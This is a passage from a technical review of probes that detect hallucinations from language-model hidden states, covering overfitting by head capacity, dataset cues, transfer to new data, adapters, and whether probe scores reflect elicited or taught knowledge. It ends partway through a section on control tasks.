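Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of p points extends to at least one separable labelling of p + 1 points. It extends to two if some dividing boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift can then put that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one adjustable parameter, so C(p, N − 1) of the labellings extend to two. Hence C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

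In a plane, a linear head has two weights and an offset, so N is 3. It can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of a square's four corners, all except the exclusive-or pattern and its reverse. For six points, it can separate 32 of the 64 labellings.

The separable share, C(p, N)/2^p, equals the probability that p − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N − 1 heads. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, N is 4,097. With 4,097 points or fewer, there are at most 4,096 tosses, so the linear head can separate every labelling, even a random one. With 8,194 points there are 8,193 tosses, and the chance of at most 4,096 heads is exactly one half. The share falls sharply around this size, from about 98.5% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400.

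Typical probe datasets fall below this threshold. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* used five-fold cross-validation, training each head on about 3,300 TruthfulQA items or 4,700 FaithDial items. A linear head on Llama or Mistral could have fitted virtually any labels for either set. Only HaluEval, with 16,000 training items, was large enough to prevent this.

Cover also calculated when the training data determine the class of a new point. In this setting, 4,096 or fewer training points never do. Whatever their labels, some heads that fit them perfectly classify the new point as an error and others classify it as correct. With 16,000 training points, about a third of new points would still be undetermined, averaged over all separable labellings. Real labels are less arbitrary because false and correct answers form clusters, which Cover's calculation leaves out. But the calculation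 shows why a perfect training score is almost no evidence of performance on new data, and why the choice among equally good fits matters so much.

L2 regularization favours small weights among heads that fit the training data equally well, and a heavier penalty allows some training mistakes to keep the weights small. On instruction-tuned models, the heavier penalty that Lee, Seo and Lim tried raised AUROC by 0.019 on TruthfulQA, 0.017 on FaithDial and 0.030 on HaluEval. The gain was largest on the largest dataset, perhaps because common software sums the loss over all items, so with a fixed setting of C the penalty becomes weaker relative to the loss as the dataset grows. A head restricted to three directions did better than the full linear head with 200 labels or fewer, but the full head did better with 500 or more.

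### A linear head with 513 free parameters

In *Grounding Probes*, Michael Rathmayr, Ádám Kovács and Gábor Recski deliberately restricted a linear head. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents, with human annotations of unsupported passages. A separate "observer" model read the documents, the question and the finished answer. The researchers averaged its middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens, trained a logistic regression on the averages for 15,090 answers, and tested it on 2,700 others.

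They fitted one version to the whole hidden state and another to its 512 leading principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Both used the default L2 penalty.

| Observer | Entries in the hidden state | AUROC, all entries | AUROC, 512 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.851 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.786 | 0.888 |
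| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 0.801 | 0.894 |

The smallest observer appears to be the best when the head uses all entries but is the worst when it uses 512 components, so overfitting had hidden the advantage of the larger models. The head on the 14B model reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on the test set. By Cover's count, a head of that size can separate half of all possible labellings of 10,242 points but almost none of the labellings of 15,090 points. It could still fit the training labels almost perfectly because many of them follow a real pattern, which leaves fewer to memorize.

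The restricted head fits only 512 weights and an offset, and it reaches the halfway point at only 1,026 labels. The restriction reduced the gap between training and test AUROC from 0.087–0.202 to about 0.01. The finished head is still a weighted sum of every entry in the hidden state, so the number of weights in a finished head can overstate its capacity.

The researchers also raised AUROC without discarding dimensions, by choosing the strength of the L2 penalty on the training data. This gave values between 0.886 and 0.900, slightly above the restricted head's for every observer. They kept the restriction because it needs no search and because the difference was below the 0.015 margin they had set in advance.

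They did not test a multilayer head, but comparing one with an untuned linear head would be even more misleading here than in the study by Lee, Seo and Lim. A multilayer head with an AUROC of 0.89 on the Llama states would look 0.10 better than a linear one.

### Noise, dataset cues and selection on the test set

A probe can fail on new data even when its training and test scores agree. Three problems can inflate a published score, and each needs its own check.

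A head that fits noise scores well on its training items and worse on other items from the same dataset. Testing on held-out items reveals this if all answers to one question are on the same side of the split. Multilayer heads are especially likely to overfit when one label is rare, as in Singh's Hinglish data. Adapters have by far the most parameters, but the heads that Obeso and colleagues trained with adapters beat linear ones on held-out answers after training on only 2,000 answers.

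Shuffling the labels cannot replace this check. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports a held-out AUROC of 0.500 for heads trained on random labels. This result rules out leaks between training and test data but not overfitting, because any head would score about 0.5 on new random labels, however badly it overfits.

A head can also learn a cue that accompanies errors in one dataset but not in others. Held-out items from the same dataset share the cue, so cross-validation can't expose it and stronger regularization won't reliably remove it. Two useful checks are testing the head on a different dataset and measuring how well a simple rule based on the cue performs. A linear head is as vulnerable as any other to a linearly readable cue. A multilayer head can also use cues that depend on a combination of features, and adapters can change what the language model attends to, which lets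 them use cues from anywhere in the text.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, show that a method that reduces overfitting to noise may not reduce reliance on cues specific to the training dataset. They trained several small heads to recognize spam or dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples, instead of keeping the classes balanced, raised AUROC by 0.045 on emails and 0.055 on honesty, averaged over the five best heads. On text-message spam, which was absent from the training data, AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.031. They compared linear heads with heads that weight tokens by attention or measure the distance to class averages, but did not test multilayer heads.

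Choosing the layer or other settings by test score inflates the result even if the training was sound. Suppose 32 layers are equally good and the test set gives each AUROC a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best layer would appear about 0.06 better than it is. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller. The risk grows with the number of settings to choose. A linear head has two, the layer and the penalty. A multilayer head adds width, depth and training time, and adapters add their rank, their position and the weight of the KL penalty.

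A third portion of data, or cross-validation nested inside the training set, catches this problem. Lee, Seo and Lim used nested cross-validation and found inflation of no more than 0.010. *Grounding Probes* had scored about 944 configurations on its test set. To measure the effect, it repeatedly picked the best of 84 combinations on one random half and scored it on the other, and AUROC fell by only 0.002. These amounts are small, but the usual gain from a hidden layer is also small.

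### Detectors trained on RAGTruth

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the type of task in RAGTruth helps predict whether an answer contains a hallucination. The dataset has three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news, and describing a business from JSON data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A rule that labels every business description a hallucination and every other answer correct had an AUROC of 0.712. The published figure for SAPLMA, the early multilayer detector, was 0.704, and the best specialized detector reached 0.746.

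A linear head could easily use this cue. When the researchers trained a logistic regression to recognize the JSON task from the last layer's hidden state, it made no ranking errors. They then compared several detectors within each task and on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives their AUC values for Llama 2 7B.

| Detector | All RAGTruth tasks together | Average within one task | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
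|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.661 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.615 | 0.503 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.571 | 0.552 |

All three lose much of their apparent performance once the answer can no longer be inferred from the task, and all are close to chance on SQuAD. A logistic regression trained and tested on SQuAD scored 0.686, so the hidden states contained a usable signal. In the opposite direction, from SQuAD to RAGTruth, the linear head scored 0.448 and the forest 0.484. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that current detectors pick up cues specific to a task or dataset.

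A flaw in the AUC figures affects comparisons between heads. For the logistic regression and the forest, AUC is equal or nearly equal to recall in most rows. This happens when researchers calculate AUC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, which makes it the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct items passed. On this assumption, the published precision and recall of another detector in the study give exactly its AUC of 0.7106. SAPLMA's AUC of 0.552 on SQuAD must come from scores, because SAPLMA flagged every answer and an AUC calculated from those decisions would be exactly 0.5.

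A linear head's decisions can fall to chance on new data just because all its scores have shifted past the cut-off. Its ranking of answers may still be useful, in which case resetting the cut-off on a few labelled examples would restore much of the performance. The results therefore show that these linear detectors fail when used unchanged, but not that they can no longer rank answers. SAPLMA's ranking, however, was poor.

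For the same reason, the study can't show whether the linear or the multilayer head transfers better. When the researchers trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, the logistic regression's average fell from 0.58 to 0.52 and SAPLMA's from 0.56 to 0.55. SAPLMA's average fell less, but it had little room to fall, and the two averages measure different things.

#### New generators and new tasks

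Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski trained probes on the same dataset, and theirs transferred better. They too found that pooling the tasks inflates a detector's score. Their best probe scored 0.894 on all the answers together but averaged 0.859 within tasks. Without further training, their probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions and answers, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues, and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries.

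Several differences could explain why the scores here are much better than the SQuAD results. These scores are true AUROCs, the head reads an average over the whole answer instead of one token, and the observers are mostly newer models. HaluEval's false answers are also unusually easy to detect. Aiersilan's linear heads reached 0.998 on them after training on the same dataset.

*Grounding Probes* also retrained its probe without each of the six models that wrote the RAGTruth answers in turn, and tested it on the excluded model's text. Because all six models had answered from the same documents, the test documents also had to be removed from the training data. With both removed, AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, with a range of −0.018 to +0.013 across the six. A new generator therefore has very little effect on a linear head's performance, at least among models from 2023. Changing the dataset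 reduced performance far more. On summaries, a task that RAGTruth covers, AUROC was 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval than on RAGTruth.

Probes can perform worse even when just the length or form of a conversation changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

### Rewording the statements

The failures on other datasets could come from the head or from the hidden states. If a model represents the truth of a statement in one wording but not another, no head on frozen states can succeed on both. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this with ten language models and four sets of true and false statements. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, rearranged them into Yoda's word order, or translated them into French and Spanish.

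They then trained new linear and multilayer heads on each altered version and tested them on altered statements of the same kind. The multilayer head had layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. This removes the problem of transfer, so a low score means that the head could not learn the distinction even with suitable training data.

The researchers measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for the language model to predict. For Llama 3.1 8B, both heads had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording, but their AUROC declined as perplexity rose. The decline was just as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in a standard test. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity.

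Negation had almost no effect on either head. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had earlier found that SAPLMA, trained on ordinary statements, failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues infer that this failure came from the trained head and not from the hidden states. The hidden states are part of the problem for typing errors and unusual word order, so a head trained only on clean text would probably do no better than the heads Haller and colleagues retrained.

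The paper's appendix gives the slope of AUROC against perplexity for both heads. It calls the slopes standardized, but some are as steep as −5.3, which is impossible if both variables are standardized. Only slopes for the same model and dataset are therefore safe to compare. The linear head's results for the two Gemma models are unusable. Seven of the eight slopes are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, presumably because the head never learned the task.

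That leaves 32 pairs of model and dataset. The multilayer head declined faster in 19, the linear head declined faster in 11, and they tied in two. Only three differences exceed twice their combined standard error. In all three, the dataset was the simplest one and the multilayer head declined faster. For the base version of OLMo 7B, for example, the multilayer head's slope was −1.45, compared with −0.79 for the linear head. Neither head had an L2 penalty, so the multilayer head may have overfitted more as the statements became harder to separate.

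### Whether larger heads lose more on new data

The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from studies with another purpose. There is at least one reason to expect larger heads to lose more performance on new data. If all hidden states in a new setting double in length or shift by the same amount, a linear head still ranks the items in the same order, because every item's w·h doubles or moves by the same constant. A multilayer head's ranking can change. For example, the unit ReLU(a − 1) outputs zero when the feature value a is 0.8, but 0.6 when that value doubles to 1.6.

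*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained safety-monitoring heads on one language model and applied them to another, using features that measure each text relative to a set of anchors. The multilayer head performed slightly worse than the linear head on the original model, and its performance collapsed on the new one. Rescaling the features with the new model's own anchors recovered most of the lost performance, but the multilayer head's R@0.1 was still below or roughly equal to the linear head's.

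Capacity alone doesn't determine how well a head transfers to new data. Adapter-trained heads outperformed linear heads by as much on HealthBench's medical answers, which were absent from the training data, as on LongFact. On mathematics, however, this advantage nearly disappeared for the 70B model.

Low capacity also does not protect a head from learning dataset cues. The mean difference is the least flexible head, with no weights to optimize, yet the direction computed from ready-made TruthfulQA answers scored 0.477 on generated ones. A low-capacity head has less opportunity to memorize noise, but it will still use whatever most clearly distinguishes the two classes in its training data.

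In Singh's cross-language tests, linear heads trained on English answers scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on English and between 0.876 and 0.939 on Hinglish, which was not in their training data. The Hinglish scores were higher because that test was easier, perhaps because the rare faithful answers stood out, so comparing the two ranges hides the drop in performance caused by changing language. Heads trained on Hinglish are a fairer baseline, and the English-trained heads scored 0.043 lower than those on average.

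Heads trained on Hindi did 0.017 better than those trained on Hinglish. But Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing words in the same Hindi questions, so the Hindi heads had trained on nearly identical items. Singh did not test how the multilayer heads transferred. To find out whether larger heads lose more performance on new data, researchers would need to compare each transferred head with one of the same kind trained on the new data, using questions that neither has seen.

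## What a gain from adapters shows: reading a representation or learning the task

Adapters raised AUROC on long answers from 0.854 to 0.894 and helped about as much on medical answers, which were absent from the training data. It is unclear from this gain whether the adapters exposed information the model already had about its statements, or whether training on roughly 25,000 annotated answers taught it which kinds of statement tend to be wrong.

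### Four claims that a score might support

Researchers could take a good score as evidence that the truth of a statement is:

- recoverable: some function of the hidden state, however complicated, gives the right label;
- linearly readable: a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries is enough;
- elicited: a little training brings it out, because the model already contains what is needed;
- taught: the training labels supplied the ability to judge it.

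The first two can differ greatly. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans but are useless to an analyst who can't decrypt them.

A hidden state could hide a label in the same way. Suppose eleven of its entries are each 0 or 1. Ten are a random key, and the eleventh is the label, flipped whenever the key contains an odd number of ones. The total number of ones in the eleven entries is then odd exactly when the label is 1, so counting them recovers the label perfectly. But each entry is 1 half of the time among both false and correct items, so the two classes have the same average. The theorem in *LEACE* then implies that no linear head can beat a constant guess.

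The theory measures this difference as usable information, which depends on a chosen family of predictors:

usable information = lowest average loss without the input − lowest average loss with the input

Each loss is the lowest that any predictor in the family can achieve. If the labels in the example are equally common, the hidden state holds 0 bits of usable information for linear heads and 1 bit for networks that can count. If a later layer did the counting and stored the result in a twelfth entry, a linear head could read it too. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that a learned representation can't contain more Shannon information about the label than the input text does, but it can contain more usable information. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes language models as constructing usable information in this sense.

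We therefore learn almost nothing about hallucination from finding that truth is recoverable from a hidden state. A reader with a perfect encyclopedia and unlimited time could label most factual sentences as true or false from the words alone, so those labels are also recoverable from any hidden state that preserves the text, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject.

### Elicited or taught

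Eliciting an ability and teaching it can produce the same rise from a poor score to a good one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against assuming that supervised fine-tuning only elicits existing abilities, because good enough demonstrations can teach behaviour the model would not have produced on its own.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell the two apart by how much the model has to absorb from the labels:

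excess description length = total loss on the training labels, each measured just before the model trains on it − n × average loss on new data after training

Here n is the number of training labels. Suppose that two models start at a loss of 1 bit per label, which is no better than tossing a coin, and that both end at 0.5 bits after 1,000 labels. The first model's loss falls steadily to 0.5 bits over the first 50 labels and stays there. Its excess over the final loss averages 0.25 bits across those 50 labels, or about 12 bits in total. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 labels, so its total excess is 250 bits. The first pattern suggests elicitation and the second suggests teaching. With random labels, the expected total is zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps on new data.

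In hallucination research, fast learning by this measure may mean either that the model already represented which statements were false or that it learned an easy cue from the labels. A rule such as "exact page numbers are usually invented" also takes only a few bits to learn. Donoway and colleagues support their argument with toy models, none of which is a hallucination detector.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) provide a clear case of elicitation. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. Yet the difference between its raw scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between the two answers by a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on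 logical structures not used in the fitting. Fitting one number can't teach a model logic, so the gain came from information already in its scores. The verdict was also linearly readable, since a linear head on a middle layer reached an AUROC of 0.964.

### The argument from unseen facts

A head could learn a grammar task from the labels. "The" is always an article, for example, and a head that memorizes the usual part of speech of a few thousand common words will label most of a new text correctly.

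Facts seem different, because learning that one chemist was born in 1867 doesn't help anyone judge the birth year of another. If a few thousand labels can't teach a head the truth about entities they don't mention, a head that scores well on those entities must draw on something the language model already had. An "unseen" entity here is one that is absent from the head's training labels, though it may have appeared many times in the language model's own training data.

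This is the best general argument for treating a hallucination probe as a reading of the model, but both of its premises and its conclusion need qualifying.

#### What a few thousand labels can teach

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information on average, so 5,000 labels carry at most 5,000 bits. If a new fact is independent of the labelled ones, the labels provide no information about it, so the first premise is right about individual facts of this kind.

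But a head can also learn regularities from labels, and these need very few bits. If a model contains 4,096 candidate rules, 12 well-chosen labels can single one out. Suppose a set of answers contains equal numbers of citations and dates, and 80% of the citations but only 20% of the dates are false. A head that recognizes only the type of entity will score every citation above every date. If we pair each false item with each correct one, the false item is a citation and the correct one is a date in 64% of pairs, which the head ranks correctly. In another 32%, both items have the same type, and these ties count as half right. The head's AUROC is therefore 0.80, and it will be just as high on entities that the head has never seen.

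Entity type is only one such cue. An exact figure may be more likely to be wrong than a round one, obscure topics have higher error rates than famous ones, and a question with two possible answers is easier to get right by luck. The main objection to the argument is that a head can use such cues to score well on unseen facts without any information about whether those particular facts are true.

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to measure how many facts a language model stores. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021), Zhong, Friedman and Chen optimized input vectors that prompt a frozen model to complete factual sentences. These vectors let the model predict an additional 6.4% of the facts in a standard benchmark. This line of work keeps the training and test facts apart, but Zhong and colleagues still doubted that the score was a lower bound on what the model knew, because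 the vectors might also have learned from the training facts. They ran control experiments to separate learning from recall. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) summarizes other work that traced part of such scores to easily guessed names and the expected type of answer.

#### A classifier that sees only the text

If the objection is right, a classifier without access to the hidden states should do nearly as well as the probe. A researcher could test this by training a text-only classifier on the same labels and split, using the same text up to the token where the probe makes its prediction.

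Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, ran a version of this test for probes that predict an error before the answer begins. Their text-only classifier used sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and took only the question as input. Their probe was a three-layer neural network on the hidden states of Llama 3 8B. Both predicted whether Llama would answer correctly.

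| Dataset and split | Text only | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, new domains, no two-way questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

The differences follow from the AUROCs. The paper itself prints 0.085 for the original Mintaka split, which doesn't match its other figures.

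On the original ParaRel data, the small encoder achieved 84% of the probe's margin over chance. Llama got nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others, so recognizing the domain was usually enough to predict whether an answer was correct. When the training and test questions came from different domains, both scores fell sharply, but the probe still scored 0.128 higher. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Once the easiest cues are gone, heads still beat chance on unseen facts, but with an AUROC of about 0.7 instead of 0.8 or 0.9.

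Seo and colleagues overstate the model's awareness of its own knowledge by equating it with the difference between the two scores, because AUROCs aren't additive and a better text classifier might find cues that sBERT missed. A larger classifier could lead to an understatement instead, since it may have learned some of the facts itself. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) uses BERT, an older language model, as its text-only baseline for predicting whether a chain of reasoning will succeed. An ideal baseline would extract as much from the text as the probed model does without storing any facts about the world, but no such classifier exists.

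A probe that scores finished answers needs a baseline that also uses the answer. Villuri and colleagues found that in ordinary generation, ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes when transferred to new data, and that crude rules for labelling answers as correct can create an apparent signal that survives transfer tests. In their logic task, by contrast, a measure of word overlap scored 0.759 and a text encoder 0.642, far below the linear head's 0.964. The head still reached about 0.90 when the invalid conclusion used almost the same words as the valid one, as in "the application builds and the module passes" with the two nouns exchanged. Word choice can't explain that result. But the premises in the prompt determine whether a conclusion is valid, while nothing in the prompt determines whether a birth date is true.

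Obeso and colleagues compared their heads with uncertainty measures and with asking the model a Yes/No question, but neither comparison isolates cues in the text. They found that both heads performed about equally well on each common type of entity. This weighs against entity type as the main cue, since a rule based on type alone would score 0.5 within any one type. Specificity and obscurity remain possible cues.

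Even if a text-only classifier scored poorly, cues in the text could still explain the gain from adapters. If such a classifier reached 0.75 on the long answers, those cues could not account for the linear head's 0.854, but the further 0.04 from adapters might still come entirely from cues that the linear head had missed. The argument from unseen facts is about a detector's whole score, so the gain needs its own test. One option is to compare both heads on pairs of sentences that differ only in the fact, such as "born in 1867" and "born in 1871", where specificity and topic are the same.

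#### What the model already had

The conclusion that a head uses information the model already had is also vague, because that information need not be a judgement that the statement is false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether the result is true. A probe that relies on this signal would flag an invented biography of an unknown person but miss a popular misconception, which the model recalls as easily as a fact.

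*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes another distinction, between encoded and known facts. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one suitable context, and as known only if the model answers correctly however the question is phrased. A model may write a wrong date even though it has encoded the right one. Adapters might help the model use the encoded date when it rereads its answer, which would be elicitation in the fullest sense. If the model never encoded the date, adapters can at most bring out a sign that the fact is unfamiliar.

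The signal may not be specific to the model, either. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, some from that model's own hidden states and others from those of a different model that had read the same question. On complete test sets of factual questions, the model's own states were no better than another model's for two of the three models tested. In mathematics, they were no better for any of the three.

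The models were either both right or both wrong in about 80% of factual cases, so a head that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On these questions, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% in all nine factual comparisons, and still none in mathematics. Heads with a hidden layer gave similar results.

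This selection exaggerates the advantage. Whatever the outside head has learned about its own model's successes misleads it on these questions, because the correct label is always the opposite of its own model's result. The experiment is good evidence that hidden states contain some private information about factual recall, but on ordinary questions that information adds little to what another model's states provide. This is consistent with the finding that adapter-trained detectors work almost as well on text by other models. The heads appear to rely mostly on knowledge that similar models share, either about the subject or about what makes a question hard.

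### An early comparison of frozen and adapted features

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared three ways to predict whether an answer is correct:

- a small neural network on the frozen last-layer features;
- the same network with rank-8 adapters in the language model;
- the adapters with a written question that asks the model whether the answer is correct, which it answers with one of two tokens.

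The study trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks. It tested six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on two versions of MMLU, one with answer choices and one where the model had to write its own answer.

The network on frozen features beat methods that need no training when questions came with answer choices, but not on open answers, where good results required adapters. The frozen head was already nonlinear, so a lack of flexibility in the head is unlikely to explain the difference. The gain must come mainly from changes to the features, which can include information that the adapters bring in from earlier tokens. However, the frozen head used the last layer, which scored lower than the middle layer in the study by Lee, Seo and Lim, so a better layer might have narrowed the gap.

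About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, and improvements slowed after about 5,000. A thousand labels carry at most 1,000 bits, far too few to supply the facts needed for 57 subjects. The adapters with the written question also did about as well on social science as on other subjects, though the training set contained almost none of it. On 62 easy programming problems, a task missing from the training data, these adapters reached an AUROC of 0.851 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.662 for asking the model. Mistral solved only 17 of the problems, so both figures are imprecise.

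Kapoor and colleagues also tested directly for topic cues. They kept the original labels but replaced every answer in the training data with an incorrect one, so only the question could predict the label. The adapted model then did about as well as the ordinary frozen head, and significantly worse than when it was trained on the real answers. Classifiers built on general-purpose sentence embeddings also matched the frozen head on open answers.

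These results suggest that the frozen head learned little more than which questions are hard. The gain from adapters depended on the answers themselves, so topic can't explain it. The answers' wording still could, because the replacement removed that along with the facts. Of the four claims, the experiment best supports elicitation, since training on a small number of labels produced an ability that carried over to new subjects. It doesn't support the claim that the correctness of open answers was linearly readable beforehand, because even a nonlinear head on the frozen features did poorly.

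### Learning a few input vectors

Adapters have tens of millions of parameters, enough that they could learn the task themselves. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* tests a far smaller intervention. The method inserts a few trainable vectors into the input, as if they were extra words, and trains them together with a linear head. The language model's weights stay frozen, but the added vectors change the later hidden states because other tokens can attend to them.

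With 4,096-entry hidden states and five added vectors, the method trains 5 × 4,096 + 4,097 = 24,577 parameters, about a fortieth as many as a multilayer head with 256 units. The table gives the linear head's AUROC first without the added vectors, then with them.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.766, 0.793 | 0.821, 0.879 | 0.514, 0.519 |
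| Qwen3 8B | 0.762, 0.856 | 0.776, 0.839 | 0.700, 0.734 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.755, 0.868 | 0.704, 0.783 | 0.737, 0.838 |

Eight of the nine gains are statistically reliable, and six of those are larger than the 0.04 that adapters added on long answers. But the linear head used the default L2 penalty, and on TriviaQA and GSM8K its score fell as the language model grew. The same pattern appeared in *Grounding Probes*, where overfitting caused it. The 32B model has 5,120 entries in each hidden state, so by Cover's count a linear head could fit about 99% of all possible labellings of the 10,000 TriviaQA training answers. Part of the gain of 0.113 may therefore come from comparing against a poorly tuned baseline.

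The smallest model gives better evidence because its hidden states have only 1,024 entries, which makes overfitting a minor problem with this much data. The added vectors still raised its AUROC by 0.027 on TriviaQA and 0.059 on GSM8K. Some of this improvement is probably genuine, and it must come from changed features because the head remained linear.

In eight of nine cases, a detector with the added vectors, run on the question alone before the model had answered, also outperformed the plain linear head run on the whole answer. Much of what the vectors bring out must therefore be about the question, either how hard such questions usually are or whether the model is about to recall the answer.

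Transfer was poor. For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers trained on two datasets and tested on the third:

| Test dataset | Linear head | With added vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Within a dataset, the results support elicitation, because the vectors add only about 20,000 parameters to steer a frozen model. But if they brought out a general representation of whether an answer is right, more of the advantage should have carried over to a new dataset. It seems more likely that they direct the model towards whatever predicts errors in one kind of question, which can include cues learned from the labels.

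### Training that also changes what the model writes

Obeso and colleagues used a penalty to keep the model's output as it was, but Ridder and colleagues designed their system, RAGognizer, to change it. RAGognizer adds the detection loss to the ordinary language-modelling loss with equal weight, to make the model both better at recognizing unsupported statements and less likely to write them.

For Llama 2 7B, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 57.0% to 13.3%. Part of the fall came from the model declining to answer more often, on 45% of all questions after training, up from 23%. Half of the test questions had no answer in the supplied documents. But hallucinations also fell from 43.0% to 15.5% on questions that the documents did answer. Training on reference answers alone reduced the overall rate only to 43.8% and raised the rate on answerable questions to 60.9%. The two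 runs probably differed in their training texts as well as in their loss, since the detection labels belong to model-generated answers. For Qwen3 4B, which already rarely hallucinated, the rate fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

Joint training changes both the hidden states and the text, so only the AUROC from before training, 0.789, describes the original Llama 2. It shows that information about hallucination was already partly readable from the model's hidden states.

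The argument from unseen facts doesn't apply to the rise to 0.896. Ridder and colleagues built their questions from facts dated after 23 May 2024, so the models that generated the data could not have learned them. They labelled a statement as hallucinated if the supplied documents did not support it, so the prompt contains everything needed for the label. A detector can learn to compare the answer with the documents, and this skill works on entities it has never seen. Detectors with no access to a generator's hidden states can learn it too. LettuceDetect, which is built on a text encoder, scored 0.956 on questions from RAGTruth, the dataset it trained on, while RAGognizer scored 0.903 without training on that dataset. On RAGognizer's own dataset, LettuceDetect scored 0.610 and RAGognizer scored 0.933.

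Of the three methods, RAGognizer is therefore the most likely to have taught the model the task. But the pretrained model may already have been able to compare an answer with a document, in which case training only made the result available at the middle layer. A learning curve of the kind Donoway and colleagues propose could help decide between these explanations.

A further test shows that RAGognizer's skill depends little on facts stored in the model. On questions about well-known entities, its AUROC was 0.961 when the supplied text agreed with what the model presumably knew and 0.938 when the text contradicted it. With no supplied text, RAGognizer could rely only on the model's own knowledge, and its AUROC fell to 0.693. The adapter-trained detector of Obeso and colleagues, whose labels came from facts about the world, did slightly better in that condition, at 0.723.

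## Control tasks and selectivity

A larger head may score higher because it reads the hidden states better, or only because it has more capacity to learn the task from the labels. Control tasks measure this capacity by testing how well a head learns randomly generated labels, which the hidden states cannot represent.

### Random labels that stay with the word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method for studies of grammar. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a head uses a word's hidden state to assign the word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective.

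The control task uses the same sentences, hidden states and 45 tags, and changes only the labels. Each word type (distinct word in the vocabulary) gets one random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. If "run" gets the adjective tag, every "run" in the training and test sentences is labeled an adjective, even where it is used as a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones, so guessing common tags is about equally accurate on both tasks.

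Grammar is useless for predicting random tags. The head can succeed only by identifying the word from its hidden state and recalling the tag that goes with it. Since each word keeps its tag, whatever the head memorized in training is still correct in the test sentences. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance on the rest. Selectivity is then:

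selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang used hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Head | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
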